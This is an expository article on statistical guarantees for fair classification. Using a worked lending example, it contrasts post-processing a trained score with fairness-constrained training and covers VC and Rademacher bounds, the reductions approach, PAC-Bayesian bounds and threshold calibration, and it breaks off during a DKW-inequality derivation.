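# Fairness guarantees for classifiers: correcting a trained model compared with constraining its training

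## Fair classification and the two promises a method can make

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose decisions or mistakes are spread evenly across different groups of people. A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". Computers learn such rules from past records, and a rule learned purely for accuracy can serve most people well while treating one group badly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises overall profit but rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

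The two main ways to make a classifier fairer are to adjust its output after training and to add a fairness requirement during training. Theorems support both approaches, but under different assumptions.

### A lender, a score and a threshold

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a lender who wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender knows each applicant's features X, such as income and housing history, and group A, such as gender or race. It also has a label Y for each past applicant, equal to 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not.

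Training on these records produces a score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of repayment. The ideal score would be the true probability of repayment given everything the lender may look at. Statisticians call this the regression function and write it as η. No lender knows η, so a trained score is at best an estimate of it. The lender then approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, the lender approves more people who will repay and more who will not.

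In an invented example, a lender has 1,500 applicants. Group 0 has 1,000 members, of whom 800 would repay. Group 1 has 500, of whom 250 would repay. The lender approves everyone with a score of 0.5 or more.

### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires equal rates of approval, whatever happens to the loans afterwards.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
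| 0 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| 1 | 500 | 225 | 45% |

The chosen definition of fairness compares a rate between the groups, and the fairness gap is the absolute difference in that rate. Here the gap is 0.78 − 0.45 = 0.33.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised earlier. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving 780 good risks from group 0 and 390 people chosen at random from group 1. Both approval rates would be 78%, but about half of the loans to group 1 would fail. This can happen unintentionally, just because the lender has few records from the smaller group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction. A lender who foresaw every repayment would approve 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a gap of 0.30.

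Hardt and colleagues therefore define fairness in terms of the outcome. Their equal opportunity criterion applies only to people who would repay a loan, and it requires the true positive rate, the share of these people who get a loan, to be the same in each group.

| Group | Would repay | Of these, approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 1 | 250 | 175 | 70% |

The gap is 0.20. The lender can close it by lowering the threshold for group 1 alone, from 0.5 to 0.4. Suppose the lender then approves another 50 people who would repay, so that both rates are 90%. It also approves another 60 who would default, but equal opportunity doesn't depend on them.

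Equalized odds does. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, the false positive rate being the share of defaulters who get a loan. Put differently, once the true outcome is known, the decision should carry no further information about the group. After the change of threshold the counts are these:

| Group | Repayers approved | True positive rate | Defaulters approved | False positive rate |
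|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 of 800 | 90% | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| 1 | 225 of 250 | 90% | 110 of 250 | 44% |

Woodworth and colleagues compare two rates and take the larger of the two differences as the gap, which is 0.14 here. The demographic parity gap has shrunk to 0.11, since 335 of the 500 applicants in group 1 now get a loan. The same rule thus has three different gaps, and a guarantee about one does not establish how large the others are.

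These rates are measured within each group, not as shares of the whole population. Woodworth and colleagues point out that with population shares, if one group's repayers made up a share of all applicants only a tenth the size of the tolerated gap, a lender could refuse every one of them and stay within the tolerance.

Another definition, predictive rate parity, requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. Ferrara recounts proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that, outside highly restrictive cases, no classifier can satisfy both this and equalized odds when the groups' underlying repayment rates differ. In the example, under the single threshold, 92% of approved applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with 78% in group 1. The lower threshold that closed the equal opportunity gap widens this gap by reducing group 1's rate to 67%.

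These rates are defined over the population, but the lender sees only a sample, so no useful classifier can be expected to equalize them exactly. If a sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, the first rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two match only if the classifier approves all of the repayers or none. Even if the rates matched in the sample, they would almost certainly differ in the population. Audits face the same problem, and Ferrara warns that apparent violations in small groups are often noise. With only 20 repayers from group 1 in a test set, changing one decision moves the measured rate by five percentage points. Theorems about learned classifiers therefore usually bound the gap between the rates by a tolerance α.

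### Where a method intervenes

Lowering the threshold for group 1 is an example of post-processing, in which the lender changes a trained model's output but not the model itself. In practice, the lender would choose the new thresholds on a calibration sample, which is data kept out of training for that purpose. The procedure needs the scores, groups and labels of the people in that sample but not their features X, so it also works on a model that another company built and keeps private. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose the correction that reduces accuracy the least.

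In-processing changes how the model is trained. The lender might minimize errors subject to a gap of at most 0.05, or add a penalty that grows with the gap. Either approach produces a different model. Pre-processing alters the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight than others.

A practical drawback of the rule with two thresholds is that the lender must look at each applicant's group when it decides. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, call such a classifier group-aware. A group-blind classifier uses only X to decide, although its training records may still include the group. Sometimes the law requires decisions to be group-blind. The US Supreme Court, for instance, has barred the use of race in college admissions.

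Blindness to the group does not produce fairness by itself, because other features can reveal the group. A person's neighbourhood or the languages they speak may reveal it almost as well as asking directly. The lender's first rule applied one threshold to everybody and still left a gap of 0.20 in equal opportunity.

### What training chooses from, and how rich the choice is

Training is a search through a set of candidate classifiers called the hypothesis class, H, which the lender fixes before looking at the data. H might contain every rule that approves people above some income, or every straight line that could divide a chart of income against debt. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training sample. A fairness constraint limits the search to classifiers in H whose gap on the sample stays within the limit.

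Errors on the sample matter only as a guide to errors on new applicants. For a single rule chosen in advance, the law of large numbers ensures that the sample error approaches the true error as the sample grows. But ERM picks its rule after comparing all the candidates on the data, and when there are very many, the chosen rule may have a low sample error by luck. The theory relies on a stronger property, uniform convergence, which Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. This property means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample errors of all rules in H are simultaneously within ε of their true errors.

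Given that property, the true error of the classifier ERM chooses is at most its sample error plus ε. Its sample error is no higher than that of the best classifier in H, because ERM minimizes sample error. The sample error of that best classifier is at most its true error plus ε. So the chosen classifier's true error is at most 2ε higher than that of the best classifier in H.

Whether a class H has uniform convergence depends on how flexible it is. This flexibility is measured by the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that members of H can label in every possible way. For example, suppose H is the set of all rules of the form "approve if income is at least t". An applicant with an income of 30,000 can receive either label, depending on t. But if a second applicant has an income of 50,000, no value of t approves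 the first and refuses the second. The class can produce every labelling of one point but not of any two, so its VC dimension is 1.

Richer classes have higher VC dimensions, and the class of all polynomial boundaries has infinite VC dimension. So does a family of sine waves with a single adjustable parameter, which shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to a class's VC dimension. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

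The dimension also determines how much data the lender needs. Sterkenburg gives ε, up to a constant factor, as √((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / m) for m training records. With 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 0.05 for a VC dimension of 1 and about 0.26 for a dimension of 100. The richer class would need nearly 39,000 records to get the same value as the simpler one.

Rademacher complexity is another measure of flexibility. It replaces the labels with coin flips, +1 or −1, and measures how well the best classifier in H can match them, averaged over the flips. A class with only one classifier scores 0, and a class that can reproduce any labels scores 1. For the income rules and two applicants with different incomes, there are four equally likely patterns of flips, and each of three can be matched perfectly by some rule. On the fourth, the best rule gets one label right and one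 wrong, which counts as 0, so the average is 3/4. The average falls towards 0 as the number of applicants grows.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that when a class cannot fit random noise well, performance on the sample reliably predicts true performance. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) prefers Rademacher complexity to the VC dimension because it adapts to the sample and covers real-valued scores as well as yes-or-no decisions.

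Both measures work poorly for very flexible models. If a class can fit random labels, its Rademacher bound is uninformative, as Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, although the model may still do well on new cases. Wilson also reports bounds that depend on how likely each solution was beforehand, not on the size of the class, and these remain informative for neural networks with billions of parameters. However, they only cover prediction error, and a lender with a fairness constraint also needs a bound on the gap.

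### The fairness promise and the accuracy promise

A fair classification method can guarantee two things about the classifier it returns, and most confusion in comparing methods comes from failing to distinguish them.

The fairness promise is that the fairness gap among new applicants is small. Hou and Zhang define this as (α, δ)-fairness, which requires the gap to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the draw of the sample and any random steps in the method. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a lender who repeated the procedure on fresh samples would get a gap above 0.05 at most one time in ten.

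The accuracy promise is that the classifier's error is close to the lowest achievable under the same fairness constraint. The difference between the two errors is the excess risk. The lowest achievable error depends on which classifiers are considered, and papers differ on this. Woodworth and colleagues compare their result with the best non-discriminatory classifier in the class H. Hou and Zhang compare theirs with the best among all possible classifiers, including those that decide partly at random. Their standard is harder to meet because it includes every classifier in H that satisfies the constraint. If H is badly chosen, a classifier with a small excess risk relative to H may still be inaccurate, because the best rule in H may itself be poor.

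Neither promise is of much use alone. A lender who approves everybody has approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates of 100% in both groups, so the gap is zero under all three definitions. Refusing everybody also makes every gap zero. These constant classifiers satisfy (α, δ)-fairness with α and δ both at zero, for any population, without any data. No learning method can offer a stronger fairness guarantee, but approving everybody in the example gets 450 of 1,500 cases wrong, or 30%.

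In this example, the single threshold of 0.5 makes 265 errors, and the rule with two thresholds, which achieves equal opportunity, makes 275. Judged by errors alone, the single threshold would be better, despite its gap of 0.20. A classifier that breaks the constraint can even have negative excess risk, because its risk is compared with that of classifiers that satisfy the constraint.

The two promises can also depend on different assumptions. For a procedure that combines constrained training with a later correction, Woodworth and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the error and the gap separately. The bound on the error grows with the VC dimension of H, which does not appear in the bound on the gap.

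### What "distribution-free" still assumes

A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution of features, groups and labels. It is class-free if it holds for any family of models the score came from, however complex. The guarantee for ERM described above is distribution-free, because uniform convergence over a class of finite VC dimension holds for every distribution. It is not class-free, because it requires the VC dimension to be finite.

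Even a distribution-free guarantee assumes something about the data. Hou and Zhang assume that the past cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the new applicant comes from that same distribution. They make no assumption about the distribution's shape, such as the common one that extreme values are very rare. Their sampling assumption fails if the population changes after training. Opinions differ on how often independent sampling from a fixed population is realistic. Sterkenburg cites Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical.

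The way a lender collects its records can also limit what a guarantee covers. Repayment is known only for people who received a loan, so a lender that trains and tests on those records is using a sample of approved applicants. A distribution-free theorem applied to that sample covers future applicants of the kind the lender used to approve, but gives no bound for the kind it used to turn away.

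## Fairness constraints in training: why the guarantee needs a limited hypothesis class

A lender who wants to build fairness into the model adds a constraint to ERM. It has m past applicants, each with features xᵢ, a group aᵢ and a label yᵢ, and it looks for the classifier h in H that

minimizes (1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], subject to gap_S(h) ≤ α_S.

The bracket equals 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the sum counts errors on the sample. The fairness gap among the same m applicants is gap_S(h), and α_S is the largest gap the lender will accept there. But the fairness promise is about gap(h), the gap in the whole population. The lender cannot compute gap(h), so a guarantee requires a proof that it is close to gap_S(h) for whichever classifier training returns.

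### Why a small gap on the sample can mislead

This is easy to show for a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the data. Suppose the lender has chosen equal opportunity and the sample contains n repayers from each group. Each repayer is then approved with probability equal to the group's true positive rate in the population, like a biased coin landing heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the sample rate differs from the population rate by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens in at least one of the two groups is at most 4exp(−2nt²). Otherwise, each rate is off by at most t, so the gap between them is off by at most 2t.

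This argument does not apply to a classifier that training picked from many candidates, because its sample gap, like its sample error, may be small by luck. If someone flips 1,000 fair coins ten times each, there is a better than even chance that at least one lands heads every time, but that coin is no more likely than the others to land heads on the next flip.

As with errors, the usual solution is uniform convergence, a bound that holds for every classifier in H at once. If H is finite, with |H| members, the chance that the bound fails for any of them is at most the sum of the individual chances, 4|H|exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

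gap(h) ≤ gap_S(h) + 2√(ln(4|H|/δ) / (2n)) for every h in H.

With δ = 0.05, the last term takes these values:

| Classifiers in H | Added to the sample gap when n = 1,000 | People per group needed to bring it down to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1,000 |
| 2^50 | 0.28 | about 8,900 |
| 2^1000 | 1.2 | about 159,000 |

A class of 2^50 classifiers is modest, since a rule with 50 yes-or-no settings has that many versions. A class of 2^1000 classifiers can label 1,000 people in every possible way. Its bound of 1.2 is useless, because no gap can exceed 1.

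The calculation treats n as fixed, but a lender who samples from the whole population does not control how many repayers come from each group. Woodworth and colleagues therefore first show that, with high probability, each count is at least half its expected value, and then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the people actually sampled.

### A model that memorizes its sample

Suppose H contains a classifier that stores the training records. It gives everyone in the sample the decision that matches their recorded label. For anyone else, it approves members of group 0 and refuses members of group 1.

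This classifier makes no errors on the sample. It approves every repayer and refuses every defaulter in both groups, so its gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds are zero, and it meets the constraint even with α_S = 0. Among new applicants, if none exactly matches a stored record, its gap is 1 under all three definitions. The class may also contain memorizing classifiers that treat new applicants fairly, but ERM does not favor them, because they have the same sample error and sample gap.

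The constraint may therefore have no effect on very flexible models. Any classifier that makes no errors on the sample satisfies equalized odds on that sample, as Woodworth and colleagues note in one of their proofs. If H can fit the training labels perfectly, the constraint excludes none of the classifiers that do so, and the lender may get the same model as it would without the constraint.

Demographic parity, by contrast, excludes a classifier that reproduces the labels when the groups repay at different rates. A memorizing classifier can still satisfy the constraint by changing some of its stored answers, which does not affect how it treats new applicants. For example, if it approves 150 of the 250 defaulters in group 1, both groups have an approval rate of 80%, and it makes 150 errors in 1,500 cases.

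Many large models do well on new cases. But the lender cannot determine from the sample gap alone whether its model will, so some methods check the constraint on separate data.

### Does the gap really grow with the class?

Adding up the failure chances of all the classifiers is a crude method, because similar classifiers tend to fail on the same samples. For infinite classes it gives nothing at all. Woodworth and colleagues use the VC dimension instead. They study constrained ERM under equalized odds as the training step of a longer procedure, and prove that with high probability the classifier it returns satisfies

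gap(ĥ) ≤ α_S + C√((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / (m·P)),

where C is a constant and P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the running example, the rarest combination is defaulters in group 0, who make up 200 of the 1,500 applicants. With δ = 0.05 and C set to 1 for illustration, the second term is 0.14 for a VC dimension of 1 and 0.72 for a dimension of 100. The corresponding figures for the error were 0.05 and 0.26. The gap is harder to control because it depends on rates within small subgroups.

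This upper bound does not by itself show that the true gap grows with the class. Woodworth and colleagues show that it can, using a construction that the following numbers illustrate. One applicant in ten is a repayer from group 1. H contains one fair classifier, which gets each person wrong with probability 5%, regardless of group or outcome. It also contains 1,000 unfair classifiers, which make mistakes only on repayers from group 1. They refuse each of these repayers with probability 5%. Each unfair classifier therefore has a gap of 0.05, and it makes its mistakes independently of the others.

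With 1,000 training records, a given unfair classifier has about a 0.7% chance of making no errors on the sample. Among 1,000 such classifiers, at least one will almost certainly make no errors, while the fair classifier has practically no chance of doing so. ERM therefore returns an unfair classifier with a sample gap of zero. For a gap of 0.10 to have an even chance of going undetected in this way, H would need about 16,000 unfair classifiers.

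Woodworth and colleagues show that for some populations and classes, the gap is at least a constant times log|H| / (m·P) with probability at least one half. The gap can therefore depend on the size of the class. But this lower bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, while the upper bound shrinks in inverse proportion to its square root, so the construction does not show that the gap can be as large as the upper bound allows.

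### What the lender gets in return

Limiting H gives the lender an accuracy guarantee that holds for every distribution. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the error of the classifier from constrained ERM exceeds that of the best non-discriminatory classifier in H by at most a constant times √((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / m). The lender does not have to estimate η well or assume anything about its shape, but the guarantee is of little use if H contains no accurate fair classifier. Correcting a trained model comes with no such general guarantee. Woodworth and colleagues give examples where the corrected model does no better than chance although an accurate fair classifier exists.

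The accuracy promise also affects the choice of α_S. A classifier that satisfies the constraint in the population may have a sample gap above a strict limit by chance, and would then be excluded. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, therefore loosen the limit on the sample. They assume that H is learnable, meaning here that it has uniform convergence with a margin B that goes to zero as the sample grows. Their definition of fairness compares the groups' average loss on people with positive labels, which is the same as comparing true positive rates when the loss simply counts errors.

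If the lender wants a population gap of at most α, Donini and colleagues set the sample limit to α + B₀ + B₁, where B₀ and B₁ are the values of B for the repayers in each group. They show that, with probability at least 1 − 6δ, the resulting classifier has a population gap of at most α + 2(B₀ + B₁) and a risk at most 2B above that of the best classifier in H whose population gap is at most α.

The proof has two steps. First, with high probability, every classifier that meets the population constraint also meets the looser sample constraint. Second, because the best fair classifier is then among the candidates, the usual argument for ERM bounds the extra risk. Oneto, Donini and Pontil set out these steps in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* for a more general problem that includes numerical predictions and continuous sensitive attributes, and they state that the learnability assumption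 must hold for any data distribution.

Loosening the sample limit can greatly weaken the fairness guarantee. With the class of 2^50 classifiers and 1,000 repayers per group, each group's rate may be off by 0.14. A lender who wants a gap of at most 0.05 would loosen the sample limit to 0.33, and could then guarantee only that the gap in the population is at most 0.61. Keeping the sample limit at 0.05 would lower that guaranteed maximum to 0.33, but it might exclude the best fair classifier, so the lender would lose the accuracy guarantee.

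### Finding the classifier is hard

These theorems describe the classifier that solves the constrained problem, but finding that classifier can take too long. Even without fairness constraints, minimizing the number of errors is intractable for most interesting hypothesis classes. A common workaround is to replace the error count with the hinge loss, a convex function that penalizes wrong and borderline scores and is much easier to minimize.

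Woodworth and colleagues prove that this is not enough under equalized odds. Let L* be the hinge loss of the best linear predictor whose decisions satisfy equalized odds. When ε and α are below 1/8, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a predictor with hinge loss at most L* + ε and an equalized-odds gap of at most α, even if it may return a nonlinear predictor. The result relies on a conjecture from complexity theory that it is hard to refute random K-XOR formulas, which are random systems of parity constraints.

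The proof places a hard learning problem in a small group. Group 1 makes up one sixteenth of the population, and predicting its outcomes accurately is known to be intractable under the same conjecture. Group 0 contains only two kinds of applicant, so it is easy to classify, and its error rates under the obvious rule match those of the best linear rule for group 1. An algorithm that does well overall must be accurate on group 0. To be fair as well, it must achieve similar error rates in group 1, which would solve the hard problem.

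This is a worst-case result, and actual lending data may be much easier, but a practical method still has to relax something. Woodworth and colleagues suggest constraining only the covariances between score, group and label. For linear predictors this is a single linear constraint, and it is equivalent to equalized odds when the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian.

### Turning the constraint into weights

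*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead relies on an existing learning algorithm for the difficult part. It reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which some records count more than others.

The method covers any definition of fairness that can be written as linear inequalities on rates, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The rates may be averages over groups of people such as "repayers in group 1", but membership of these groups must not depend on the classifier. This excludes predictive rate parity, because it averages over the people the classifier approves. For demographic parity, the method compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate. In the running example, the overall rate is 0.67, with group 0 0.11 above it and group 1 0.22 below it. Both differences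 are smaller than the 0.33 gap between the groups.

Agarwal and colleagues also let the lender choose a distribution Q over the classifiers in H. To decide a case, the lender draws a classifier from Q and applies it. The error and the approval rates of Q are weighted averages of those of the individual classifiers, so the problem is linear in Q, and Q can achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than any single classifier in H.

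The method then adds a price λₖ for violating each constraint k, and forms the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = sample error of Q + Σₖ λₖ × (sample violation of constraint k by Q).

This defines a game between two players. One chooses Q to minimize L, and the other chooses the Lagrange multipliers to maximize it, with their total capped at B. At the equilibrium, Q approximately solves the constrained problem. It may still violate a constraint by about 1/B, because the violation might reduce the error by as much as 1, while the cap limits the penalty to B times the violation.

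To find the equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues use the exponentiated-gradient algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. Set each price in proportion to the exponential of a running total for its constraint. All the totals start at zero.
2. Find the classifier in H that minimizes L at these prices.
3. Increase the running total of each constraint that this classifier violates, and reduce the totals of those it satisfies with room to spare.
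4. Stop when neither player could improve on the average of its choices so far by more than a chosen amount ν.

The final Q gives equal weight to the classifier from each round.

The second step is an ordinary learning problem with unequal costs. Suppose the price on group 1's shortfall from the overall approval rate is 0.1 and the other prices are zero. Approving one more person in group 1 raises that group's rate by 1/500 and the overall rate by 1/1,500, so the shortfall falls by 2/1,500. At a price of 0.1, this is worth 0.2 of an error, since one error adds 1/1,500 to the error rate. Approving one more person in group 0 raises only the overall rate and costs 0.1 of an error. The training records then have these weights:

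| Group | Outcome | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repaid | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | Defaulted | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Repaid | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Defaulted | 1 | 0.8 |

Any algorithm that accepts weighted records can train on them without being given the fairness definition. If it had each person's group and the exact value of η, it would approve people in group 1 when η is at least 0.4 and people in group 0 when η is at least 0.55, much like a correction after training. A group-blind classifier has to approximate these thresholds using only the features that the hypothesis class H allows.

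### The assumption behind the reductions theorem

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the Rademacher complexity of H on m records is at most C·m^(−β), for some constants C ≥ 0 and β ≤ 1/2. They also require the lender to loosen each sample constraint by a matching amount. For demographic parity, if group a has m_a records, the amount is

C′(m_a^(−β) + m^(−β)), with C′ ≥ 2C + 2 + √(ln(4/δ)/2).

Given enough rounds and a large enough cap B, the error of the resulting Q is within a term of order m^(−β) of the error of the best Q that satisfies the population constraints. Each group's approval rate differs from the overall rate by at most the permitted amount plus a term of order m_a^(−β). For two groups, both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 4δ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The fairness guarantee is weaker for the smaller group, as in the finite-class calculation.

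Agarwal and colleagues point out that β = 1/2 for most families of classifiers, including neural networks. The assumption can still be demanding, because C depends on the size of the class. If a class can reproduce any labels on the lender's 1,500 records, its complexity does not fall as the sample grows to that size, so C has to be large. The loosening then exceeds 1, and the constraint permits any classifier.

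Even for the simplest classes, the theorem is too loose to be useful to a lender with 1,500 records. With C = 0, β = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the loosening for group 1 is about 0.25. The original model's approval rate for group 1 was 0.22 below the overall rate, so it would already pass the loosened constraint. Agarwal and colleagues did not follow the theorem in their experiments and set the allowance between 0.001 and 0.1. This is reasonable in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee the results.

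The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm always finds the classifier in H with the lowest weighted error, which is the same intractable problem as before. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which need not find that classifier. The theorem also allows for many rounds, with a bound that grows with the square of the sample size when β = 1/2.

A randomized classifier may treat two identical applicants differently. If the lender wants a single rule, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of penalty weights for the fairness constraints and picking the classifier with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. That classifier may be less accurate than the randomized one or slightly exceed the fairness limits. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension. With four groups it has three, or six for equalized odds,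 and the search requires too much computation.

### Making the constraint convex

Donini and colleagues keep a single model and change the constraint. They replace the error count with the hinge loss, and the difference in true positive rates with the difference in average score among repayers. This makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it.

For a linear score, the new constraint makes the average scores of repayers in the two groups equal by requiring the model's vector of weights to be at right angles to the difference between their average features. If repayers in group 0 have, on average, 10,000 more in income and 5,000 more in debt than those in group 1, and these are the only two features, each unit of debt must count against an applicant twice as much as a unit of income counts in favour. The lender can enforce the constraint on a linear model by transforming the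 features before training.

However, equal average scores do not ensure equal approval rates. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score above zero, and every repayer in group 0 scores 0.2. In group 1, half of the repayers score 1 and the other half score −0.6. Both averages are 0.2, but the lender approves all the repayers in group 0 and only half of those in group 1.

Donini and colleagues bound this discrepancy. In each group, they compare the repayers' average score with the average of the score's sign, which is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The true positive rate gap on the sample can exceed the gap in the relaxed constraint by at most half the sum of the two groups' absolute differences. In this example, the differences are 0.8 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.5, equal to the hidden gap. The lender can calculate the bound from the training data, and Donini and colleagues report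 that it was small in their experiments. The lender still needs the learnability assumption to extend the result from the sample to the population.

### Replacing the size of the class

All these bounds loosen to account for every classifier that training could have returned. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead loosen according to how far training moved from a starting point. Before seeing the data, the lender chooses a prior π, a distribution over H that may favour simple classifiers. Training produces another distribution ρ, and the lender draws a classifier from ρ for each decision. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ is from π.

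Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, extend an earlier bound for equal opportunity to any fairness gap that is a difference between two groups' risks. With n relevant people in each group, it becomes

gap(ρ) ≤ gap_S(ρ) + 2√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ)) / (2n)).

If π is uniform over a finite class and ρ puts all its weight on one classifier, the divergence is ln|H|, and the bound is close to the finite-class bound. It improves on that bound when ρ stays spread out. If ρ gives equal weight to one in every 150 classifiers in H, the divergence is about 5, and with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.16. That term is the same even if H has 2^1000 members, for which the earlier bound was 1.2. The bound still holds for every distribution, but the lender only learns after training whether it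 is small enough to be useful.

The guarantee covers the randomized classifier, which may behave very differently from the classifiers it draws from. Bastian and colleagues give an example with two equally likely classifiers whose risks are opposite in the two groups. In lending terms, one could approve everybody in group 0 and nobody in group 1, and the other could do the reverse. Each has an approval-rate gap of 1, but the mixture approves half of each group and has a gap of zero. A lender who drew one classifier and used it for a year would have the maximum gap all year. The same concern applies to the randomized output of the reductions approach.

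Bastian and colleagues therefore also derive a bound for a fixed majority vote. The usual method gives only an upper limit on the vote's error, which is twice the error of the randomized classifier. A fairness gap is a difference between two risks, so bounding it also requires a lower limit on one of them. They obtain both limits by bounding how often the randomized classifier errs when the vote is right and when it is wrong.

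They then trained models by minimizing a weighted sum of the bounds on error and unfairness, so each model has its own guarantee. They tested this on census income, criminal recidivism, German credit and medical expenditure data, using votes among simple rules that each compare one feature with a threshold. For demographic parity, the bounds were tight except for the fixed vote on the medical data, which had the most features. On several datasets, the fixed vote had a lower error than the randomized classifier but a larger gap. The experiments do not show that the bounds would be as tight for large neural networks, which are much more complex than these models.

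Other researchers measure how much information a trained model contains about its training sample. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to derive information-theoretic bounds for demographic parity and equalized odds. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) shows that the demographic parity gap on the sample is close to the gap in the population if the model contains limited information about the groups and features in the sample. A model that stores its training records contains too much of this information for the result to give a useful guarantee.

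Zamani and colleagues stress that limiting what a model reveals about group membership is a separate requirement and does not ensure that the measured gap carries over to new data. Their analysis also covers repeated retraining. If a lender tries twenty fairness settings on the same data and keeps the one that looks best, the information from all twenty attempts counts towards the bound.

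## Correcting a fixed score: why the fairness gap can be bounded for any model

The bounds for constrained training loosen as the hypothesis class grows, because training could have returned any classifier in the class. Post-processing keeps the trained model fixed and chooses only how to turn its scores into decisions. That choice is equally simple for every model, so the lender can bound the fairness gap without knowing how the model works.

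### Decisions derived from a score

Hardt and colleagues call a classifier "derived" if it uses only the score and the group, possibly with some randomness. In the simplest case, the score is a model's yes-or-no decision. A derived rule then consists of four probabilities, which are the chances of approving someone the model approved and someone it refused, in each group. The true and false positive rates are linear in these probabilities, so finding the most accurate derived rule that satisfies equalized odds is a linear program.

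In the running example, the single threshold of 0.5 gives group 0 a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, compared with 70% and 20% for group 1. The best derived rule keeps each approval in group 0 with probability 79%. In group 1 it keeps every approval and also approves 5% of the refused applicants at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 24%. The rule makes about 407 errors, compared with 265 before the correction and 450 if everybody were approved.

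The lender can do better by using the scores themselves. As the threshold for a group falls, its true and false positive rates both rise, tracing out the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires only that both groups have the same true positive rate. If the curves are continuous, one threshold per group achieves this without randomness.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but their curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The lender can also reach points below a curve by randomizing between two thresholds. It approves everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and flips a biased coin for those in between.

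The group whose outcomes the score predicts less well therefore limits what the lender can achieve for both. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.4 for group 1, which gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 44%. In group 0, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same true positive rate with a false positive rate of 30%. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to randomize some decisions in group 0 until its false positive rate is also 44%. The total number of errors rises from 275 under equal opportunity to 303, because 28 more defaulters in group 0 get loans, while the decisions for group 1 stay the same. Hardt and colleagues see these extra errors as an incentive for the lender to build a better predictor for every group.

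Their analysis ignores sampling error by assuming that the lender knows the joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes. They make this assumption because, with yes-or-no decisions, the distribution has only eight parameters, which can be estimated accurately from a reasonably balanced sample. A guarantee for a lender with a limited sample needs a further argument.

### From matched sample rates to a bound on the gap

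The argument is simplest for demographic parity. The lender freezes the score and then draws a calibration sample of n new applicants from each group. It picks a threshold for each group so that the approval rates in the sample are equal, for example by approving the 450 highest-scoring applicants out of 1,000 in each group.

For group a, let F_a(t) be the share of the population with a score of at most t, and let F̂_a(t) be the corresponding share of the calibration sample. A threshold t gives an approval rate of 1 − F_a(t) in the population and 1 − F̂_a(t) in the sample. Because the lender picks its thresholds after looking at the sample, it needs a bound on the difference between these rates that holds for all thresholds at once.

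The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one:

P(maxₜ |F̂_a(t) − F_a(t)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

The probability that this fails in at least one of the two groups is at most 4exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(4/δ) / (2n)).

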